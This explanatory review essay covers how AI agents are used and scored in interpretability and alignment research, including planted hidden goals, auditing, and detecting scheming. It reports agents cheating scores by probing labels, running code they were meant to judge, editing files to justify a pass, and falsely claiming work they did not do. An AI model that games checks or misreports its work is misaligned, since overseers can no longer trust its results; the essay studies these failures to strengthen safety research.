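The expert answers are also open to dispute. Experts had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues found that the head gave most of its attention to the previous token in only 42% of 150 passages of general text. The label may still be accurate for the narrower prompts the experts studied. But a judge that follows the published answer would mark the agent wrong, even though the agent may have found something real.

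Another problem is that the models may remember the answer. When asked about the Mary-and-John circuit without any experiments, Claude listed its components and their roles, and GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling it. Claude had not mentioned that it remembered the circuit while it worked. To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed about 70%, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but at lower noise levels it is unclear whether it remembered the answer or worked it out from the remaining real results.

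### Scores that need no published answer

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues proposed checking whether the heads that an agent groups together are interchangeable. An attention head has one set of weights (KQ) that determines which positions it reads from and another (OV) that determines what it passes on. The researchers swapped each set in turn between two heads, ran the model on 40 examples and measured how much its predictions changed. The distance between the heads is

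dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where h₁ and h₂ are the two heads and each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much one swap changes the model's probabilities for the next word. If two heads do the same job, swapping them changes little and the distance is small.

A grouping's silhouette score is higher when heads are close to the others in their group and far from the rest. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), which runs from −1 to 1. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

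On five of the tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. On four of the five, groupings with higher scores also tended to match the experts' more closely, which suggests that the measure has some validity. But an agent that remembered the published groups would also score well, and one that sorted the heads correctly would lose no points for describing every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

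Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested their agent on 84 small transformers instead of published circuits. Other researchers had derived each transformer from a short program for a task such as counting or sorting, and that program determines the role of every component. For each component, the agent chose one of five labels, which a script can check, and described the role in words, which two language models graded against the known answer.

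Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent got 79% of the labels right but scored only 0.58 out of 1 for its descriptions. With a smaller Qwen model, it got 67% and 0.25. Since 44% of the components share one label, an agent could get that many right by giving every component that label. Label accuracy, which a program can check, was a poor guide to the quality of the explanation even when the answer was known. The language models' grades agreed well with those of human judges, so grading explanations is feasible when the grader has the answer, but it usually doesn't have one for a circuit in an ordinary model.

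### An agent that reviews research

A reviewer can check whether the work supports its conclusion even without an answer key. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a reviewing agent that reads a project's code and data as well as its report. It checks coherence, or whether the work followed its plan and the results support the claims. It checks reproducibility by having an agent repeat the work without seeing the report. It tests generalisability by trying the findings on a new model, new data or a related task.

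Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by research agents and 10 by people. A human expert filled in the same yes-or-no checklist as MechEvalAgent for each project, and their answers agreed more than 80% of the time on each of the three checks. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts identified and reported 51 issues they had missed. The experts took 2.2 hours per task on average, while MechEvalAgent typically took less than half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for the human ones.

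Some of the failures were serious. One research agent concluded that its results strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another computed a key number from only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. In Tan's experience, agents also report removing components to test a claim when their code never removes them. A reviewer needs the code to catch these failures. When Bai and colleagues withheld the code from MechEvalAgent or did not let it run code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average.

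The agreement figures need some caution. Three of the authors served as the experts, with one per project, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would have agreed. If all 51 extra issues are real, MechEvalAgent found 118 of 138 issues and the experts found 87. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had also built and tested it. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

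Automated review brings the score closer to the goal by making some neglected checks easier to run. An agent can establish that the code runs, that rerunning it gives the same numbers and that the conclusion doesn't contradict them. But a project can pass all these checks and still explain correct numbers wrongly, and Bai and colleagues accept that a pass does not guarantee high quality. The generalisability check comes closest to testing the explanation itself, but reviewers have trouble agreeing on it. MechEvalAgent sometimes looked only at whether the early layers of a new model had broadly the same function, which the experts considered insufficient. Tan concedes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate a reviewing agent. For now, researchers compare it with human experts, so part of the problem is now whether to trust the reviewing agent rather than the agent that did the research.

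Capabilities researchers can also use reviewing agents. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents' findings overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases, though the agents found fewer of the overly lax tests. An agent reviewing a claimed improvement to a training recipe has an easier job, because it can train the model again and compare the loss. An agent can also rerun an interpretability project to confirm its numbers, but it must then judge whether they support the explanation.

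## Giving interpretability a score that machines can optimise

Interpretability has no score as dependable as held-out loss is for capabilities research. Tan argues that automation will not advance the field until researchers automate at least part of the evaluation. Defenders of a head start for interpretability can reply that someone could build such a score by measuring how useful an explanation is rather than whether it is true. Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, and Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to do this in *Prospects for alignment automation* in March 2025. They count a method as interpretability if it uses a model's internals and outperforms methods that study only the model's behaviour.

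### How the reward works

The scheme has a target model M, a research agent that invents methods for interpreting M, and an execution agent that uses them. One round goes as follows:

1. The research agent, which has a set of training tasks to work with, writes an interpretability method I in the form of code.
2. A program runs I once on the weights and activations of M and stores the product, v, which might be a set of SAEs or a map of circuits. This step takes no account of the tasks to come, and its cost does not count towards the score.
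3. The execution agent attempts tasks that the research agent has never seen, without any help from I. The program records how well it does and how much computation it uses.
4. The execution agent attempts the same tasks again, this time with v.
5. The program rewards the research agent for the gain in performance and the saving in computation, averaged over the tasks, and uses that reward to train it further.

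Pfau and Irving write the reward as

R = E_{t∼T} [ R_t ( E_{x∼t} [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ].

Here T is the distribution of tasks, t is one task drawn from it, and x is an input from that task. I(x, t, v) is the method's result for x using the stored product v. The inner E averages over inputs and the outer E over tasks, while R_t converts the result on task t into a reward. The comparison with the behavioural baseline appears only in the paper's pseudocode, where R_t depends on the gain in performance and the reduction in computation.

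Because the tasks are unseen, the research agent cannot raise its score much by building a tool for a single question. A probe for one property might help with only one task, whereas a good account of the model's general structure should help with many. However, the pseudocode scores every new method on the same unseen tasks, so the research agent would adapt to them after enough rounds. A final test therefore needs a third set of tasks. Pfau and Irving allow for one and expect about 25 tasks to be enough for all three sets.

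### One task with invented numbers

A suitable task has an answer that takes a lot of work to predict from the model's behaviour but little work to check. Knowledge of the model's internals must also, at least in principle, make the answer quicker to find. The task need not relate to safety. A few unsuitable tasks would do little harm, because the program can drop those that are hard to check and the others would only slow the learning.

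One task Pfau and Irving suggest is estimating how much each example in a prompt helps the model. Suppose a prompt contains eight solved coding problems, followed by a new one for the model to solve. The Shapley value of an example is the average rise in accuracy from adding it, across all possible orders of adding the eight. The numbers below are invented.

To find the exact values, a researcher tries all 2⁸ = 256 subsets of the eight examples on 50 new problems, which takes 12,800 runs of the model. Automated tests check the solutions. The runs take a lot of compute, but the researcher can use the same answers to check any number of methods, so checking takes little compute per method. A new target model requires a new set of answers.

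Without help, the execution agent tries 40 selections, or 2,000 runs, and its estimates have a correlation of 0.70 with the true values. With v it needs only 200 runs and reaches 0.75. If a is the correlation, c is the number of runs in thousands, and λ is the value placed on saving a thousand runs, a simple reward is

r = (a_with − a_without) + λ(c_without − c_with).

With λ = 0.1, this gives 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.23. Another method that raises the correlation to 0.85 but saves no computation scores 0.15, so the research agent would learn to favour the faster method. With λ = 0.01, the faster method scores only 0.068, less than the more accurate one. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that the scheme might work only if this trade-off is tuned precisely, and that finding the right setting by trial and error could take too many resources.

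They say that such a reward would put interpretability in roughly the same class as the problems in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks where progress is predictable as compute grows. But they estimate that its time horizon would be 100 to 10,000 times longer. An agent tuning a small language model can get a new loss every five minutes, whereas each interpretability reward requires a new method, a run of that method on the target model, and two attempts at every task. A good score would therefore remove one advantage of capabilities research, but capabilities research would still get faster feedback.

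### Whether looking inside the model helps

All the tasks concern what the model outputs for given inputs, so an agent with unlimited runs of the model could solve them without interpretability. The stored product v is therefore useful only if it provides a shortcut, and whether current tools can provide one is an empirical question.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this on 720 fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma 2 model. Each copy answered yes-or-no questions according to a hidden rule. For example, one question was whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it, and the rule used between one and four of those facts. Some copies had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. GPT-5.1 received ten questions with a copy's answers, sometimes together with the output of one interpretability tool, and proposed a rule.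 GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new questions. The table shows how often its predictions matched the copy's answers.

| Extra information for GPT-5.1 | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
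| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate how much each fact contributed to the answer. Only relevance patching and a simpler gradient method consistently helped. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better. A program that looked only at the ten answers, but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost as high as relevance patching. An auditor would seldom know the form of the rule in advance, but the result shows how much the value of looking inside a model depends on the strength of the behavioural baseline.

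Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. If W is the tool's output, D the answers already seen, V the model's explanation, and Y its answer to a new question X, then

gain in best achievable accuracy ≤ √(½ Info(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Info is the conditional mutual information, or how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. A tool that reveals nothing new cannot improve the predictions, however accurately it describes the model's internals. The SAE features seem to have had this problem, since Zhong and colleagues found that they were no better than chance at showing whether a fact was part of the rule. More behavioural data also leaves less for a tool to add. With only three answers available, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points where the explanation was missing or false, and the gain shrank as the number of answers grew.

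Prediction accuracy may undervalue what a tool reveals, though. When there was no explanation, relevance patching raised GPT-5.1's score for identifying the facts in the rule by 16.8 points out of 100, but raised its prediction score by 4.7 points. GPT-5.1 often identified which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough.

Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the agent that used these tools. Claude Code tested 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for about $600, and people did little more than keep it running. This is close to Pfau and Irving's scheme, although Zhong and colleagues did not train the research agent on the reward and used only one kind of task. Accuracy rose from 80.7% with relevance patching to 82.7% on the car rules, and from 79.2% to 80.6% on two other kinds of rule, but these gains are mostly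 within the margin of error. Claude Code combined existing tools, improved the prompts and had a program propose candidate rules, but more than 45 discarded attempts produced no new source of information about the model.

One agent's day of work is little evidence of what a long training run could achieve. But the agent could evaluate its ideas easily and still found few that helped, so a clear score with a known answer is not enough by itself to bring quick progress.

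### Judges and long-term goals

Many of the most important safety questions do not fit this scheme, such as whether any input would make the model behave dangerously. A program can search for such inputs, but in practice another language model has to judge whether the resulting behaviour is dangerous. Pfau and Irving rule out using judges as training targets, because the research agent would learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of explaining the target model. They suggest developing a method on tasks with firm answers and only then applying it to the search for dangerous inputs. They say it is uncertain how strongly that search could be optimised before it began to fool the judge.

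The method would also have to work on questions unlike those it was trained on, and they expect its success to depend on the question. Several of their tasks require finding out what the model can do at its best. A method that is good at those might also distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary mistake, because both problems involve the parts of the model that produce its capabilities. They are less hopeful about detecting a model that is scheming towards a long-term goal. If the goal spans periods ten times longer than any input in the training tasks, the method is not rewarded for representing it.

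Capabilities researchers who want a better coding model can train on coding problems and test on similar ones, but interpretability researchers who want to detect scheming have to train on something else and hope that the method carries over. A year later, Pfau, Irving and two colleagues warned in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating research tasks without clear criteria of success could lead to convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

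### What success might produce

Even if the optimisation produces methods far better than any that people have developed, Pfau and Irving do not assume that these methods would explain the model. They give five possible outcomes, each describing the level at which progress would stall for a year after the first successes.

| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| Full decompilation of the network, in concepts that correspond to ours | 5% |
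| A breakdown into something like circuits or features that accounts for much of the model's performance | 35% |
| A collection of tools for separate tasks, with no systematic insight for human researchers | 25% |
| Purely behavioural methods beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

They think the first outcome would be nearly enough to solve the alignment problem. In the second, a method explains everything except the performance gained from the last tenfold increase in training compute. In the third and fourth, the score would rise without anyone learning much about how the model works, and they estimate that these two together are as likely as the first two. They think rewarding short descriptions might prevent this. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, is looking for a general measure of that kind, which would compare explanations by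 how compactly they account for a model's behaviour. But finding a satisfactory measure may require a theoretical breakthrough, and the scheme with many tasks was meant to avoid the need for one.

A commenter on the post objected that this might be automated research, but not interpretability research, because v need not be comprehensible to anyone. The post's author agreed that the product might not be an interpretability method in today's sense. It fits the usual meaning only in that the method analyses the model's weights and a fixed agent can use the product without further training. That may be enough for an automated monitor, but a person who has to decide whether to trust a new model would have to trust the monitor as well.

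Researchers in the pragmatic programme already judge their work in a similar way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team said it would measure its progress by results on proxy tasks. If proxy tasks are good enough to guide people, they are also a natural target for agents, though people can notice when a task no longer measures anything useful and choose another.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

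Two experiments at Anthropic give better evidence that agents can optimise a safety score. In both, agents looked for better ways to train a model and measured how it behaved afterwards. Neither experiment was interpretability research, because the agents were not asked to explain that behaviour.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements as a guide. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

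PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The terms are the test scores of the strong model after training by the weak one, of the weak model itself, and of the strong model after training on the correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model trained on the correct answers scored 80% (invented figures), a PGR of 0.23 would mean that the strong model trained by the weak one scored 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that it scored 79.4%.

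The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They shared findings on a forum, worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues had given each agent a different, loosely described direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did almost three times as well as the human researchers, instead of four times as well.

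The best method also worked on two other datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the test doesn't show how the best method, which had scored 0.97, would have done.

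The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Because they could submit predictions without limit, they could also learn a correct label by changing one answer and seeing whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. Capping submissions prevented this only when the cap was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours.

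Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective measure of success, and that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research does. The problem also resembles capabilities research in that its aim is a more accurate model. One method that reached 0.93 used a probe, which searched the strong model's activations for a direction corresponding to truth. But the agent's score depended only on the student's accuracy, not on whether the direction represented truth.

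### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model, with about 30 minutes on one GPU per attempt and up to 48 hours overall. Three to five benchmarks supplied the score. On each benchmark b, the program computed how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved,

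closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly every case they reduced the misbehaviour in simulated conversations. Using several benchmarks was important because methods developed on only one did not generalise. Some benchmarks relied on language-model judges, so moderate optimisation against a judge can produce real improvement. However, roughly 150 methods were scored per failure, which is far less optimisation than in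 Pfau and Irving's scheme, which would train an agent on its reward over many rounds.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of many noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but this may be due more to the difficulty of getting a training method right without running it than to the quality of the ideas. A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 further runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 runs in which agents chose their own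 direction. The two groups did about equally well.

Chen and colleagues also had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents had optimised for that audit, so the two scores are less comparable than they look. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods from the main experiments, mostly repeated submissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

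Chen and colleagues state several limits that bear directly on interpretability. They say their results may not extend to research that lacks benchmarks or automated audits, and that even the benchmarks they used are only proxies for how a model behaves in deployment. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They add that the agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the benchmarks were fixed. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a single remedy would take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

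## Which mistakes later results expose

Researchers can work with imperfect scores if later results expose their mistakes. Suppose an agent recommends a new mixture of training data because it lowered the loss of a small model. If the advice is bad, the next large model will probably do worse than its developers expected, or customers will prefer a competitor's, and the developers will look for the cause. Now suppose an agent examines a model's activations and concludes that the model has no hidden goal. If the agent is wrong, the model may keep behaving well for as long as that serves the goal, and the developers might not discover the mistake until the model causes the harm they wanted to prevent.

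### Direct feedback and safe feedback

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note by Charlie Griffin to his colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, is about this contrast. He starts from a trade-off that also exists in medicine. Giving a drug to patients is the most direct way to find out what it does, but a patient may die if the drug fails. A petri-dish experiment harms nobody, but a drug that works in a dish may not work in people. Griffin thinks capabilities research and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, may face different versions of this trade-off.

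A company that wants economically productive AI can gradually move to more direct tests. The financial and legal risks grow as it does, though Griffin expects fairly smoothly, and an irresponsible company could in practice learn something even from the riskiest test. Direct results also help with judgements that are hard to make in isolation. Few people could say exactly what makes a good document on company culture, but a company can see what happens to its profits. Similarly, a research idea may be hard to grade on the day an agent proposes it, but a good one eventually improves benchmark results. Griffin claims only that the feedback is not the dangerous part, not that building more capable AI is safe.

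For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it did, nobody could correct the system and try again. Safer tests measure something else, and Griffin distrusts some of them because agents trained to produce work that looks good to human evaluators may learn to produce work that only looks good. He leaves open whether researchers can find tests that are both safe and fairly direct, and he considers this a crux for whether automated alignment research can keep up.

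The contrast is less sharp for day-to-day capabilities research. Revenue arrives months after the research, and a new model combines many changes, so a company can't tell from poor sales which change was at fault. If a team wrongly rejects a good training idea, it will never learn of the mistake from its sales figures, although it might from a competitor. Griffin accepts that the rewards in capabilities research may be sparse, and he regards sparse rewards as a problem the two fields share more equally. But a company that makes such a mistake mostly loses money and time, and it can usually try again.

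### Three classes of research

Some kinds of research depend more on late feedback than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three classes by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, which includes much capabilities research, people mainly check whether a definite metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Biology and physics belong here, along with some capabilities research and much alignment research. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, experiments and formal proofs don't help much, so people have to judge the work by thinking about it.

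The classes depend on which tests are available, not on how original the thinking is. Carlsmith counts Einstein's theory of relativity as a great conceptual breakthrough, but not as conceptual research in his sense, because people could check it with experiments and mathematics. He is optimistic about automating normal science because people have a good record of evaluating it. He is more worried about conceptual research, where lasting agreement is rarer.

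Carlsmith also has a partial answer to arguments like Griffin's. Agents that cheat on tests or tell people what they want to hear cause problems in capabilities research too, so companies have a strong financial reason to solve these problems, and alignment researchers can use the solutions. But he cautions that mistakes may matter less in other fields, and that the solutions may come only after AI progress has already become very fast. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* similarly argues that safety research isn't drastically different from other research, though it grants that safety research may be harder to verify and may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs.

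A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue from AI, and later by the world's output of chips and electricity, but have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. The commenter added that capabilities research can recover from nearly any failure, and concluded that it may simply be easier to automate, however much work goes into automating alignment research. Carlsmith replied that he thought this very possible.

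Most interpretability research looks like normal science. Carlsmith mentions that neuroscience progresses slowly because scientists have limited experimental access to the brain. Interpretability researchers can read every activation in a model, change any of them and run the same model again. This access should make their mistakes easier to correct than those in neuroscience. Mistakes are harder to correct in the last step, when someone judges from a collection of findings that a model is safe to release. Carlsmith regards that step as at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

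### Why automated research could hide its mistakes

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine that last step in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They warn that safety assessments could be misleading even if the research agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work. The cause is fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Recognising a bus in a picture isn't a fuzzy task, because people do it reliably even though they would struggle to write down the criteria.

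Two fuzzy tasks matter most to them. The first is deciding how much evidence a measurement provides about alignment. Researchers can't directly observe whether a very capable model would do serious harm, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests and probe readings, and must judge how relevant these are. The second is combining many findings whose possible errors are related.

Scientists have often been wrong about fuzzy questions and later corrected themselves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. This kind of correction works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment lacks a safe way to make such corrections. If an assessment is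 too optimistic, a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. But there are several reasons to expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find:

- Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby tell the model under examination that it is in a test.
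- Agents produce far more research than people can review carefully.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be beyond human reviewers altogether.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that current models already mislead people, citing results that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will present failed work as successful, but not that reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, and predict that they will become harder to catch.

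Numbers make the problem of related errors easier to see. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, each paper's method would miss a scheming agent half the time, and none ever raises a false alarm. If the methods fail independently, all ten miss a scheming agent with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

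Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption, in which case they would miss any scheming agent. Then

P(all ten miss | scheming) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

P(scheming | all ten find nothing) ≈ 0.101 / (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9%.

The chance is now about 9%, roughly ninety times the first estimate, and it would stay there even if agents wrote ninety more papers on the same assumption. In capabilities research, ten papers could also share a false assumption about training, but a full-scale training run would expose it.

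Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others may remain unknown, particularly if many copies of one model did all the research.

### Which interpretability claims a test can correct

These arguments are about alignment research in general, and they apply much more to some interpretability claims than to others. The table sorts five kinds of claim by what could show them to be wrong. The times are rough estimates.

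| Claim | What could show it is wrong | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| This attention head moves information about this token to the next position | Patching the head, or checking where it attends | Minutes |
| This circuit produces the behaviour | Disabling the circuit, or patching everything else | Minutes to hours |
| This feature stands for Portuguese text | Portuguese passages on which it is inactive, or others on which it is active | Hours, if somebody looks for them |
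| This model has a certain hidden goal | Tests in which a model with that goal should behave differently | Days, if the tests are safe to run |
| This model has no deceptive goal | The discovery of one | Possibly only when the model acts on it |

A researcher can test the first two claims immediately, though only on the prompts they have. Haklay and colleagues needed only 150 passages of general text to check a supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M, but somebody had to think of making the check. Agents could make many such checks with little effort. Such mistakes therefore give capabilities research little advantage, and later interpretability research does expose them. For instance, interpretability researchers found faults in SAEs by testing them.

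The last claim differs from the others because it covers every input the model could receive and every mechanism it could contain. If an agent reports a hidden goal, a reviewer can examine the evidence and try to reproduce the behaviour. If the agent reports that there is none, the reviewer can repeat the search, but a second search with the same blind spot will also find nothing. Behavioural tests may not help, since a deceptive model may behave well whenever it recognises a test, which is one reason to examine its internals.

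Capabilities researchers seldom need a claim of this kind. They can make progress by finding one method that works better than the old one, even if they overlook many other improvements. Many uses of interpretability are similar. For example, researchers who suppress a model's awareness of being tested can see whether its behaviour changes. Griffin's argument therefore applies most strongly to interpretability as a source of assurance that a model is safe, and weakly to the study of particular mechanisms.

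### Tests on models with planted goals

Defenders of automated interpretability can reasonably reply that when researchers plant a hidden goal in a fairly weak model, they can tell whether an auditor has found it, and a wrong answer harms nobody. This is close to the safe, direct feedback Griffin was looking for.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the largest set of such models described so far in this comparison. Each plays a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, appear only in certain contexts.

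The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. One way of planting it used 3,000 example conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents describing an assistant that behaved that way. At first, the models' answers to questions about the behaviour often revealed it, so the researchers collected the prompts that had produced those answers and trained the models on rewritten answers that didn't. The stricter concealment method also used the original answers as examples of what to avoid.

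The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most settings, use one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent made 896 attempts per setting, 16 on each model.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
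| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which may bring out things it has learned to hide. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. Neither requires access to weights or activations. Both helped only when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, it did about as well as with chat alone.

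The tools that used the model's internals did less well. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The most useful tools were activation oracles, which are language models that describe activations in words, and steering based on confessions. SAEs helped little on any type of model, as in Zhong and colleagues' test with hidden rules.

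The experiment also shows how planted behaviours can expose a mistake. Running the full agent on every version of a tool would have taken too long, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the models using a quicker score, which measured whether a tool's output contained useful clues. Some tools that scored well didn't help the agent. The agent used them too little, failed to separate the clues from the noise, or noticed clues without drawing the right conclusion. The researchers would have had difficulty discovering that the quick score was misleading if they hadn't planted the models' behaviours themselves.

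### From planted goals to natural ones

A success rate of 58% is still a long way from assurance. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds 58% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

Even this calculation is generous, because every model in the set had a hidden behaviour and the agent had to make ten guesses whether or not it had found anything. The experiment therefore measures how well an auditor identifies a behaviour that it knows is there. It doesn't measure a false-alarm rate or test whether an auditor can correctly conclude that a model has no hidden goals. Models with nothing planted would be easy to add to future tests.

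It is harder to know whether planted goals resemble those that might arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures interpretability tools by how much they help an agent predict a model's behaviour. Researchers plant these behaviours with narrow fine-tuning, and the paper warns that results can vary greatly with how they trained the model and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to natural behaviours.

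The results of Sheshadri and colleagues give some support to this doubt. The text-completion tool found 86.6% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents when those models had received the milder training against confession. Its gains were smaller on models that had learned from conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stricter training. In the calculation above, a success rate of 86.6% would reduce the suspicion from 10% to 1.5%, while a rate of 34% would reduce it only to about 7%. To know which rate applies, an auditor of a new commercial model would have to know which planted models it resembles, and a model whose goal arose unintentionally over a long training run might resemble none of them.

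The differences between training methods could also help interpretability. A natural goal might leave clearer traces than a planted one, for instance because it influences more of what the model does. But nobody can measure how well a method finds natural deceptive goals without knowing which models have them. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty with training agents on easy tasks and hoping they do well on fuzzy ones. They propose developing a theory that predicts when such transfer works, or improving people's ability to check the fuzzy tasks, perhaps by breaking them into parts that are easier to judge.

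Auditors could also practise on misbehaviour that developers have already discovered in real models and that nobody planted. These cases have a known answer, but they are likely to be the easier ones, because the misbehaviour was visible enough for somebody to notice.

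## How AI agents perform at interpretability research

Several experiments from 2026 measure how well agents do interpretability research, each testing a different part of the work. In SAEScientist-Bench, a benchmark Tan and colleagues released in September, an agent looks for the SAE feature that matches a given concept. Khan and colleagues gave their agent a circuit and had it explain each component. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system that can start from little more than a research topic.

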